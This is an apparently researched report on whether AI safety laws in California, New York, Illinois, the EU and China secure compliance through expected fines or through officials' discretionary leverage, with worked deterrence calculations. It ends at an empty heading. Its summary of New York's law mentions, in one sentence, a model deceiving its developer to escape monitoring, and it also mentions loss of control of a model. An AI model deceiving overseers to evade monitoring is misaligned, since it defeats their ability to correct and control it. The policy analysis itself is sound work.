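# Whether AI safety rules work through penalties or through discretionary state leverage

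## What AI safety rules require and what a state can do to a company that breaks them

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that require companies building AI to guard against the harm it can do, from deceptive synthetic video to help with making a biological weapon. Most are recent. China has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022 and public generative AI services since 2023. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. California, New York and Illinois have each adopted a law on the most capable models.

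People disagree about why a developer would obey AI safety rules. Some credit the expected cost of fines, while others credit officials' power to keep a product off the market, enforcement that grows harsher only when a company resists, or the damage done by bad publicity. The disagreement is partly about what "works" means. It can mean that the company does what the state demands or that the conduct behind the rule becomes safer, and either can happen without the other.

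### The main duties

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires some AI companies to publish a safety framework. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these larger companies must write, publish and follow a document covering ten topics. The topics include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using the model inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.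 The developer, not the state, sets the capability thresholds.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most powerful ones, to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate the risks they find, as lawyers at Wilson Sonsini explain in the firm's WSGR Data Advisor.

Incident reporting is strictest in New York and Illinois. The final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if that happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

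China has the fullest rules on labelling synthetic content. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to attach both a visible label and a metadata identifier, and platforms that distribute the content must check for the identifier, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. China also has the most demanding registration duty. Public generative AI services that can influence opinion must complete a procedure called filing, and a security assessment where required, before they launch.

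Illinois has added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so.

### Maximum penalties and powers to stop a service

The American figures below come from the three state acts, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European ceiling comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the fining provision. China has no single AI statute. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists separate measures with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as lead regulator, and those measures rely on older general laws for their penalties.

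| Rule | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcing body | Power to stop a model or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes: in serious cases it may request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
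| California SB 53 | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, through the courts | None in the act |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As California, plus a disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for not filing the statement | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for the daily penalty | No order to stop, but operating without a filed statement is unlawful |
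| Illinois act (statement from 2027, framework and audit from 2028) | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for the daily penalty | Same as New York |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Lawful training data, content controls, complaint handling, filing | No fine of their own; general laws apply | CAC with other ministries | Yes: suspension of the service |
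| China, labelling measures (2025) | Visible labels and metadata identifiers | No fine of their own; general laws apply | CAC with other ministries | Through the general laws |
| China, Cybersecurity Law (as amended from 2026) | Network security, control of unlawful content | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | CAC, police and telecoms authorities | Yes: suspension of business, closure of a site or app, loss of licences |

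In the European row, Article 101 sets a single ceiling on fines for four kinds of intentional or negligent conduct: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, refusing access to a model for evaluation, and ignoring a corrective measure that the Commission has requested. Some secondary accounts wrongly give Article 101 a lower tier, of €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, for companies that supply false information. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that the lower figure belongs to Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products.

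Older accounts of New York's law are out of date for a different reason. The legislature first set the penalty caps at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

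The maximum fine is much larger in Europe than in California. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is $300 million, or about eleven days of revenue, while the Californian maximum is $1 million per violation, or less than an hour of revenue. The gap may be narrower in practice, because SB 53 does not define a "violation" and a prosecutor could try to count each missing document as a separate one. Still, it would take about 300 violations, each fined at the maximum, to match the largest European fine.

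China's top fine under its Cybersecurity Law is close to the American caps. The Personal Information Protection Law allows a much higher fine for grave breaches (50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover), but it applies to an AI company only where personal data is at issue. China differs most from the American states in the last column, because officials can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a fault. The company's loss then depends on how much business the service brings in.

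The New York and Illinois filing rules resemble licensing rules but are much weaker. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement need only include little more than names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and neither act gives officials grounds to reject a complete one. A company that never filed would owe $365,000 a year, plus its share of the administrative costs and any other applicable penalties.

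### Four channels of influence

Behind these provisions lie four ways in which a state, or the public, can move a company.

Fines deter through the expected penalty, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability that the authority will impose it. For a company that calculates this way, a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine should matter as much as a certain fine of $100,000.

This report uses "discretionary state leverage" to mean officials' power to decide, case by case, whether a company gets something it needs, such as a permit, a contract or entry to a market. Licensing and control of market access are both examples. Officials' discretion matters as much as their power. A Chinese security assessment before launch gives officials something to withhold, while a New York disclosure statement gives them little to withhold.

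Officials apply informal pressure through requests, warnings or threats that have no binding legal form. The WSGR Data Advisor reports that the EU AI Office has said it prefers to try "technical compliance dialogues" with providers before using its formal powers. In China a regulator may summon a company to a regulatory talk (*yuetan*) and tell it what to correct.

A reputational penalty comes from people outside the government. It is the loss a company suffers, beyond any fine or compensation, when customers, investors, partners or staff learn of its misconduct. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns clients about lost goodwill among AI users in the same passage as the Attorney General's penalties.

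Illinois's act combines fines and a registration duty with publicity. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, and each developer must post a summary of its audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But incident reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state will release only anonymised, aggregated information about them. California and New York have similar exemptions. A customer could therefore learn that an auditor found a developer's controls inadequate, but could not learn from the state which developer lost control of a model.

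The channels also affect one another. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account commitments the provider has made under a voluntary code of practice. It can also fine a provider under Article 101 for ignoring a request to withdraw a model. If a provider withdrew a model after such a request, an observer would struggle to tell whether it did so to avoid a fine or to avoid losing the European market.

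### Obeying the state and becoming safer

SB 53 could work in the sense that developers obey it without working in the sense that it makes AI safer. A developer that sets lax thresholds, publishes them and keeps to them meets the framework duty, whatever its models can do, while a developer with excellent safeguards breaks the law if it reports an incident late, on day 20. The California legislature's stated aim was more transparency. Its findings add that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", which the act encourages but does not define.

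The Chinese rules have the same gap. A provider can attach every required label, and users can still strip the metadata and pass the video off as real. The state's filing demands cover unlawful content and public opinion as well as user safety. Prompt compliance shows that the state can control a service, but whether the service has become less dangerous depends on which dangers one has in mind.

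### Why the cause of compliance is hard to establish

This report uses "compliance" in the strict sense of doing what a rule requires because of the rule. Measuring it requires knowing both what the company did and what it would have done without the rule.

The public often cannot see even what the company did. A published framework is easy to check, but it is hard to check whether managers followed it on the day they decided to release a model. Under SB 53, the public evidence comes mainly from documents that the developer writes and may redact. Whistleblowers can provide some of the missing evidence. The Illinois audits should provide more, but they are not required until 2028.

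It is even harder to tell what a developer would have done without the law. The findings in SB 53 state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks, and New York's legislature repeated the point almost word for word. So a framework on a large developer's website in 2026 is weak evidence that the law made the developer publish it. The law may still affect companies that lag behind, or deter a company from quietly dropping a promise, since a developer must now publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But that deterrence is hard to observe, because the promise stays in place. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that state's bill. Their support would make equal sense if the act required little they were not already doing or if they expected real costs and wanted their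 competitors to bear them too.

The number of sanctions a state has imposed doesn't show how well the threat of them works. If a state has never imposed a large fine that its law allows, every company may be obeying out of fear, or companies may be ignoring the rule while no official checks. The same is true of suspensions and refused licences. Each sanction that a state does impose marks a company that the threat failed to deter, even if the example frightened others.

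The EU's timetable offers a partial test of whether penalties drive compliance. Duties on new general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. If providers' conduct changed sharply when those powers took effect, that would support the penalty explanation. If it did not change, the explanation would be weakened somewhat but not ruled out, because every provider knew the date in advance and had good reason to prepare for it.

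## The case that expected penalties produce compliance

The penalty explanation rests on a general theory of law-breaking, which the economist Gary Becker put into its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Becker treated an offence as an ordinary choice, which a person makes if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. Offenders therefore differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but need not differ in their basic motives. The theory covers tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. It arguably suits large companies better than robbers, because companies employ people to estimate costs and risks before they decide.

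### When complying costs less than breaking the rule

For a regulated company, the theory comes down to one inequality, which Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, present as a "compliance game". A company complies when

**k < p(F + L)**

Here k is the cost of compliance, meaning the extra money, staff time and delay that the rule causes. The probability of a sanction, p, is the chance that a violation ends in payment, which requires the authority to notice the violation, prove it and decide to punish it. F is the fine, so the expected penalty is pF. L is the other losses that a sanction brings, such as legal fees, repair costs and lost customers, which researchers have tried to measure separately.

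A change in p has a larger effect than an equal percentage change in F. A 10 percent rise in p raises the right-hand side by 10 percent, because p multiplies both F and L, while a 10 percent rise in F raises it by less, because L does not change. Darapaneni and colleagues also conclude that the probability of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. Becker argues that the comparison depends on attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral company treats a certain fine and a gamble on a larger one as equal if the expected penalty is the same. A cautious company is deterred more by the gamble, and a company that likes risk is deterred less.

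Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, their survey of the field, that deterrence depends on how likely and how large a company believes the penalty to be. In the first years of a law, there is no record of cases from which to estimate the likelihood. The first fine may then have a large effect on companies that did not pay it, because it raises their estimates. This effect is called general deterrence, while specific deterrence is the effect on the later conduct of the company that did pay.

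### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue can save $50 million by skipping a legally required safety test, and that L is zero.

California's law caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Under that cap, even if the fine is certain (p = 1), a developer that skips the test pays $1 million for one violation and saves $50 million. Skipping the test would lose money only if a prosecutor proved more than 50 violations or L exceeded $49 million.

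If the maximum fine is 3 percent of revenue, as in the EU, the developer risks $600 million. Complying is then cheaper than risking the fine once p, the probability of being fined, exceeds 50/600, or about 8.3 percent. Delay raises this threshold to about 12.2 percent if the developer expects to pay four years later and discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, because the fine is then equivalent to about $410 million today (600/1.1⁴). If an authority has even odds of noticing the skipped test, even odds of then proving the violation and even odds of then imposing the maximum, p is 12.5 percent, just above the higher threshold.

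The answer also depends on the other assumptions. For this developer, $50 million is less than one day's revenue, and a test that delayed a major release for weeks could cost several times as much. If k were $200 million and the penalty were paid immediately, p would have to exceed one in three. If the test still cost $50 million but the authority usually imposed a fifth of the maximum penalty, p would have to exceed about 42 percent.

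A larger fine (F) can also lower the probability of punishment (p). Becker observes that offenders with more to lose from a conviction have more reason to spend money on lawyers and appeals. A developer facing a $600 million fine can afford to litigate for years, which lowers p and postpones payment. The developer may also settle, and Polinsky and Shavell note that settlements weaken deterrence because an offender accepts one only if it is better than the expected result of a trial. The state can compensate by raising the fine.

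### Why fines and not something else

Supporters of this view also have reasons to prefer fines to other sanctions. Becker's main reason is that fines waste fewer resources. A fine moves money from the offender to the rest of society, while a prison term uses up guards' labor, buildings and the prisoner's time. Suspending an AI service is similarly wasteful, because its users lose something and the state collects nothing. Fines also require less knowledge, because an authority can set a good one if it knows the harm and the cost of enforcement, whereas setting a good prison term also requires knowing how strongly offenders respond to longer sentences.

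Statutory fines also limit the officials who impose them. A statute publishes the maximum fine in advance, so the company, its investors and its competitors can all see what a violation may cost, and an official can't exceed that maximum because the company has annoyed the government for some unrelated reason. The company can also contest a fine in court, where California's Attorney General, for example, must show what the rule required and how the developer broke it. If an official instead hints quietly about the company's next government contract, the company has no formal decision to appeal.

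Fines set at a percentage of turnover, such as 3 percent, also have the advantage of growing with the company. A $1 million cap might frighten a start-up, but the same firm could ignore it a few years later. Economic theory gives this argument only partial support. Jeremy Bentham, who worked out much of deterrence theory in the eighteenth century, wanted fines to depend on the offender's wealth. Becker disagreed because he thought the right fine depends on the harm, not on the offender's income.

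The two positions are easier to reconcile for AI developers. A developer with more revenue usually has more users, so a faulty model could harm more people and the developer has more to gain from an early release. Turnover is therefore a rough proxy for both harm and gain. It is a poor proxy for a small laboratory with a dangerous model, which may be one reason to have a fixed alternative such as the EU's €15 million.

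### How large a fine should be

Polinsky and Shavell base the fine on the harm done rather than on what the company saves. If a violation does harm h and the authority punishes it with probability p, the best fine is h/p. The expected fine is then p × h/p = h, so a company breaks the rule only if it gains more than others lose.

This standard can differ from simple obedience. Suppose that skipping the test in the example creates a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster, for an expected harm of $100 million, and that p is 10 percent. The best fine is then $1 billion. The $600 million ceiling is well below that, but it still makes this developer run the test, because the expected fine of $60 million exceeds the $50 million saving. A similar developer whose test cost $80 million would skip it, even though the test would prevent $100 million in expected harm. The same expected fine would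 also make a developer comply with a rule requiring a $50 million test that prevents no harm.

Becker's best-known result is that raising fines is a cheaper way to deter violations than raising the probability of detection, because inspectors cost money and a higher fine costs the state very little. An authority could halve the probability of detection and double the fine, which would leave the expected fine and its deterrent effect unchanged. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that the fine should be as large as possible and the chance of having to pay it very small.

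Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons not to rely on huge fines that are rarely imposed. Such fines heavily burden anyone who dislikes risk, and people regard them as unfair when the offence is minor. If small violations carry the same fine as large ones, someone who has decided to break the law also has no reason to choose the less harmful way of doing it. This last problem applies to AI laws that set a single maximum fine for many kinds of violation, unless officials and courts impose lower fines for less serious violations.

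Fairness also affects how regulators use their powers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators find it difficult to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, because governance can reduce risk but not remove it. The paper concludes that the standard companies must meet in practice drops to something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. A developer that anticipates this leniency will expect a fine, F, far below the legal maximum. Becker's trade of fewer inspections for bigger fines then fails because regulators don't impose the bigger fines.

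Enforcement errors weaken deterrence further. If an authority clears a guilty company with probability a and punishes an innocent one with probability b, a company in Polinsky and Shavell's model breaks the rule whenever its gain exceeds p(1 − a − b)F. Wrongful punishment reduces deterrence because a company that may be fined anyway gains less by obeying. If a is 20 percent and b is 10 percent, the break-even probability in the worked example rises from 8.3 to 11.9 percent. Both kinds of error are more likely when a law leaves its key terms undefined.

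The same survey suggests a reduced fine for developers that report their own incidents. A developer that hides an incident faces an expected fine of pF. If the law sets the fine for self-reporting slightly below pF, reporting becomes cheaper than hiding, and deterrence hardly weakens. The authority also saves the cost of an investigation and may learn of the problem early enough to limit the damage.

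### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because they cannot pay more than they have. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, and then spend too little on safety, because it would bear only the first $100 million. In Shavell's model, injurers must pay for any accident they cause. Those with fewer assets take less care, and those with assets below a certain level take none.

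AI developers could be in the utility's position. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum for casualties and damage but no upper limit. A bad enough incident could cost more than even a large developer owns, and a fine would then add nothing to what the developer stood to lose.

Defenders of fines can answer that a state need not wait for a disaster to impose one. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it after the tank ruptures. The fine for the substandard tank can be much smaller because it has to match only the expected harm, not the full damage. In the worked example, no developer could easily pay for a $10 billion disaster, but one with $20 billion in revenue could pay a fine based on $100 million in expected harm. Most AI safety rules likewise punish a missing framework or a late report whether or not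 anyone was hurt. But officials must then judge beforehand which conduct is dangerous and how dangerous it is. They have long experience with storage tanks, but for a new model they may have little besides the developer's own tests.

Compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements are other remedies. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either can improve decisions about whether to engage in a risky activity, but that both may shut out companies that ought to be allowed in. Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the company is, and otherwise makes the company less careful. The 1986 paper gives the example of an insurer that cannot tell how well a utility trains its plant operators. An insurer would probably find it at least as hard to judge how well a developer tests its models.

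Shavell also lists direct safety regulation, which helps if companies must take the required precautions before engaging in the activity. That is a concession to the rival view, because such a precondition resembles a licence more than a fine.

### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also backfire. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, they introduced a fine at six of the ten centres, chosen at random. Parents there were charged 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, if they were ten or more minutes late.

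The six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. The four other centres went from 10 to about 9. In week 17 the researchers removed the fine, and lateness at the six centres stayed high, at about 19 a week.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. One is that parents had not known the consequences of repeated lateness and had feared something serious, such as the exclusion of their child. The small fine gave them reason to think that nothing worse would follow. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. In the inequality, F rose by 10 shekels, but L, as the parents perceived it, fell by more. A low cap on AI fines could have the same effect if it led a developer to believe that $1 million was the worst that could happen.

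The experiment is weak evidence against large fines, however. The fine for illegal parking in Israel was 75 shekels at the time, so the day-care fine was small even for a minor offence. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The effect may not be robust either, since survey respondents asked later to imagine the same situation said a fine would make them more punctual.

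Becker accepts that a fine is a price, and he considers a prison term a price too, paid in months instead of money. If the price covers the harm, he thinks the law has achieved its purpose. He makes an exception for crimes such as murder, where no payment could compensate for the harm and other punishments must accompany fines. Rules against catastrophic risk plausibly fall under this exception.

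### Managers who do not pay the fine

A manager usually makes the decision to skip a test, but the shareholders bear the cost of the fine. By the time the company pays, the manager may have collected a bonus for the early release and moved to another employer.

Polinsky and Shavell reply that a company facing the right expected fine has good reason to control its staff, which it can do by monitoring them, writing penalties into their contracts and withholding their pay. In simple cases it does not matter whether the state fines the company or the employee, because the two can shift the fine between them by contract. But the company can recover only what the employee owns, and no company can recover $600 million from an executive. In such cases, they argue, the threat of imprisoning the employee may be worth its cost, even if the company could pay the whole fine.

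*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites an example of personal penalties from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can penalise senior managers who breach its conduct rules. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois fine the developer instead, as does Article 101 of the EU AI Act. Their effect on a manager's decision depends on how the board responds to the threat of a fine. A fine affects the people in charge more directly when they own a large part of the company, because they then bear some of it themselves.

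### What the theory predicts

The expected-penalty theory is distinctive only if L excludes whatever officials can withhold case by case. If L included anything a company might lose, including its permits and government contracts, the inequality would fit every case of obedience. No evidence could then distinguish the theory from the view that companies comply because of officials' discretionary power.

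It then predicts that compliance will rise with F and with p, regardless of how much the company depends on the state. Two developers with the same compliance costs, possible fine and risk of detection should behave alike, even if one sells mainly to government agencies and the other only to private customers. A developer with $20 billion in revenue should also take European duties more seriously than similar Californian ones, because the possible fine is much larger, unless Californian officials are far more likely to act or can prove a great many violations at once.

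Evidence that companies change course when officials threaten their permits or contracts, even though the size and likelihood of the fine have not changed, would count against the theory. So would evidence that companies ignore a large and likely fine from a government that has nothing else they need.

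## The case that discretionary state power produces compliance

Some observers think companies obey safety rules because they depend on the state for permits, contracts and market access, regardless of the size of the fine. A fine takes part of a company's money after officials prove a violation. Officials who refuse or suspend a permit can stop the company from earning any money, often without proving anything first.

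### From dependence to concession

Officials have leverage over a company when they control something it needs and cannot get elsewhere. A developer whose customers, engineers and data centres are all in one country cannot easily leave it, whereas one that sells worldwide can do without a small country's market.

The officials then signal what they want. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) defines a threat of regulation as any statement or act by which officials with power over a company express or imply that they want its conduct to change. The officials need not mention a consequence, and outsiders seldom see the exchange. Álvarez Ugarte reviewed 92 events from 2021 that a court described in *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over federal pressure on social media companies, and found that 67 were emails, calls or meetings. The Supreme Court later found the evidence in the case lacking,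 so the count better shows how officials communicate than whether they coerced anyone.

Officials sometimes signal their displeasure in public as well as in private. In July 2021 a White House official sent Facebook an angry email, and two days later President Biden said that platforms were "killing people" by failing to deal with disinformation. Nick Clegg, a Facebook executive, then wrote to the Surgeon General that he was keen to "de-escalate and work together".

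At this point the company does not know how far the officials will go. They may do nothing, delay its next permit, or close its service. Officials have a reason to leave this uncertain, since the company would know the most it could lose if they stated a limit.

The company therefore gives way early, while a small concession is still enough and officials have not committed themselves to a sanction. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) recounts a case from American telecommunications that went roughly this way. In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the industry to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' right to reach the applications of their choice. The commission had adopted no such rule, but it opened an investigation into Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls.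 In less than a month, the company promised to stop and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing. Courts later found that the commission lacked the authority to make rules of this kind.

The $15,000 can hardly explain why the company complied, but the cost of fighting a federal investigation might. A defender of the penalty explanation could count that cost as an ordinary loss from enforcement.

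### What officials can withhold

Requiring permission to launch gives officials leverage over developers before their products have any users. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2024) treats China's security assessment for generative AI as a licensing requirement. A developer waiting for approval has already paid to train its model but cannot yet earn anything from it, while competitors with approval are signing up customers.

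Officials can use app stores to reach many developers at once, including some that have no office in the country. In August 2023, shortly before China's generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. Zhang also describes how Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, in April 2018 for circulating inappropriate content. The authorities then required ByteDance to add human oversight to its recommendation algorithm and align its content with socialist values. The suspension changed ByteDance's conduct, but whether it made users safer depends on one's view of the content.

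Procurement gives the state the most leverage where it is a large customer. The US Food and Drug Administration sends companies warning letters that allege a violation and set a deadline. In some cases, Brito notes, the agency has also advised government purchasers not to deal with a company until the company settles the matter. The federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, so the company can often do little but comply. If the company sues, the agency argues that it has not yet made a decision for a court to review.

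Export licences give officials leverage over foreign sales. The US Commerce Department can require a licence for a named item without writing a general rule, by sending the company an "is-informed" letter. The department applied its export powers to AI in June 2026.

Officials who approve mergers can block a deal or sometimes undo one. Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* reports that China's National Development and Reform Commission told Meta to reverse its $2.5 billion takeover of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, on security grounds. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June 2026. Even a very large fine would have left Meta owning the company. Control over share listings gives officials similar leverage, because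 a company that has promised its investors a listing date loses money and credibility if officials delay it.

Some measures fall on individuals. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets officials ban the people responsible for serious violations from senior posts for a period. Chinese authorities have also barred leading AI researchers from leaving the country, as the host mentions in *The Platform State*, a 2026 episode of the Sinica podcast. Such measures partly solve the problem of managers not bearing the cost of a corporate fine, because a company can make up an executive's lost bonus but cannot lift an exit ban.

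### A month offline compared with a fine

Consider again the illustrative developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, and suppose that half of it comes from AI models. If officials take the models offline for 30 days, the developer loses

**$10 billion × 30/365 ≈ $820 million**

After 22 days, the suspension has cost more than $600 million, the largest possible European fine. The losses also begin on the first day, without a trial.

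Skipping the $50 million safety test stops being worthwhile once the chance of a 30-day suspension exceeds about 6.1 percent (50/820). For the maximum fine, if paid at once, the threshold is 8.3 percent.

Lost revenue is an imperfect measure of the developer's loss. If 60 percent of the models' revenue covers running costs that end when the service stops, the suspension costs the developer only about $330 million, less than the maximum fine. But if a tenth of customers switch to a competitor and stay away for a year afterwards, the developer loses another $1 billion in revenue.

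The $820 million figure also applies only if one state can close the whole business. If a country's users bring in a fifth of the models' revenue, a 30-day suspension there costs about $164 million. A European fine isn't limited to local revenue, because its ceiling is a share of worldwide turnover. Suspension is therefore most powerful in the developer's home country or its largest market.

Uncertainty can make the threat much more powerful than the 30-day figure suggests. Suppose the developer sees a 90 percent chance that officials will do nothing, an 8 percent chance of a 30-day suspension and a 2 percent chance that they will shut it out for a year. Its expected loss is

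**0.08 × $820 million + 0.02 × $10 billion ≈ $266 million**

Three quarters of this comes from the year-long exclusion, which the officials may never have mentioned. A published maximum penalty would remove that part of the calculation if the company believed nothing else could happen to it.

### Wu's defence of threats

Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) argues that officials should sometimes govern by threat. Most legal scholars regard threats as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process, but Wu thinks they can be the better choice when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, such as just after the invention of a technology or business model. He finds them much harder to justify in settled industries.

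The argument for agency threats rests on the problems with the alternatives. An agency that makes a formal rule too early uses poor information to set a policy that may last for decades, and court challenges then prolong the uncertainty. If the agency waits, the industry settles its norms and business models while nobody represents the public. A threat is faster than a rule, and Wu holds that officials can usually retract one that proves unnecessary. A company that thinks the agency is bluffing can also refuse to comply and see whether the agency acts.

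AI seems to meet Wu's condition. California's SB 53 sets its computing threshold in the statute, so the legislature must act to change it. But an official can write to a developer about a risk that nobody had heard of when the legislature voted.

In a reply to Wu, Brito calls this a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and later abandon it, and American law also allows emergency rules. Brito argues that officials who know too little to write a good rule also know too little to make a good threat. Brito also doubts that officials will readily retract threats, because they have a reputation to protect.

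Yet Wu and Brito agree that threats change what companies do. Brito's case depends on it, since a threat that everyone ignored would do no damage. They disagree about whether the change is an improvement. Brito observes that Wu's only test of whether a threat has "worked" is whether the company changed its behaviour, which shows only whether the company obeyed.

Wu's essay is also weaker evidence for discretionary leverage than it first appears, because many of the threats Wu has in mind are warnings of a formal case that might end in a fine. A company that gives in to such a warning may be responding to the expected penalty. Supporting the leverage explanation requires cases in which officials could withhold something the company wants.

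### Zhang's account of laxity and crackdown

China supplies many cases of discretionary state power producing compliance. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022) offers a theory of when Chinese officials use this power. The theory covers online platforms such as shopping and ride-hailing apps, though Zhang expects it to apply to other fields.

According to the theory, China's top leaders have great authority but little specialist knowledge, so they delegate regulation to agencies whose officials answer to their superiors. While the leaders are promoting growth, regulators avoid actions that might slow it. Regulators also have little reason to report problems upwards, and censorship limits public complaints. Problems therefore build up until they threaten social stability or otherwise alarm the leaders.

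The leaders then mobilise the whole bureaucracy. Agencies competing for authority use the chance to expand their own, and they tend to go too far because courts rarely restrain them. Zhang's main example is the crackdown that began in October 2020, in which officials halted Ant's share listing and then investigated Alibaba and Didi.

Zhang calls companies in this system "pliant". They obey orders while trying to shape the policy behind them. They could sue the government, but few do, because lawsuits are costly and the companies will need the same officials' goodwill afterwards.

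Zhang has since developed the theory in a book, *High wire* (2024), which describes Chinese regulation in terms of hierarchy, volatility and fragility. In an interview with The Strategist, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes repeated cycles of easing and tightening. On this account, a rule may have little effect for years and then become urgent within days, even though its text and maximum fine have not changed.

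The theory explains the size of the swings better than their timing. After a crackdown, almost any earlier period of weak enforcement seems to have been leading up to it. To predict one, a forecaster would need to know which problems will alarm the leadership, and much of that information is secret.

### Over-compliance and misuse

A company that does not know where the limit is will stay well away from it. It may withdraw lawful and useful products, and officials may never learn what it gave up. Advocates of leverage can reply that excessive caution is acceptable when the possible harm is catastrophic. That reply holds for a developer that delays a model to test it properly, but not if the developer is cautious mainly about what officials can see, such as a chatbot's political answers, and neglects the security of its model weights.

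Conceding early also makes sense only if it satisfies officials, and sometimes it doesn't. ByteDance moved the data of TikTok's American users to servers run by the US company Oracle, as Álvarez Ugarte recounts, but Congress still passed a law against the app's Chinese ownership in April 2024. Brito describes a smaller company that made Buckyballs, a desk toy of small, strong magnets that some children swallowed. The company changed its labels, put five warnings on the packaging and instructions, and cooperated with the Consumer Product Safety Commission on a recall. Brito says the commission's threats drove it out of business anyway. Children may well have been safer as a result, but other companies could conclude that cooperating gains them little.

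Officials can use the same powers for purposes that have nothing to do with safety. In 2025 ABC took Jimmy Kimmel's show off the air after the FCC's chairman publicly pressed it to do so. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) criticises the FCC's threats against broadcast licence holders and the Federal Trade Commission's letters to Apple and credit-card networks. Such cases support the claim that leverage makes companies obey, but they undermine the hope that it makes their conduct safer, because a company that fears for its licence will yield just as readily whether or not the demand is a good one.

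American law limits this kind of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten companies with regulatory sanctions to make them break ties with advocacy groups the officials dislike, as Lakier (2026) explains. But the rifle association brought that case, not the companies under pressure. Álvarez Ugarte argues that such lawsuits are rare because companies seldom resist and outsiders seldom find out. He proposes that officials keep records of their contacts with companies and disclose them regularly. Without such records, if officials quietly pressed an AI developer to weaken a safeguard, its users might never learn that they had grounds to sue.

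### Political access and national champions

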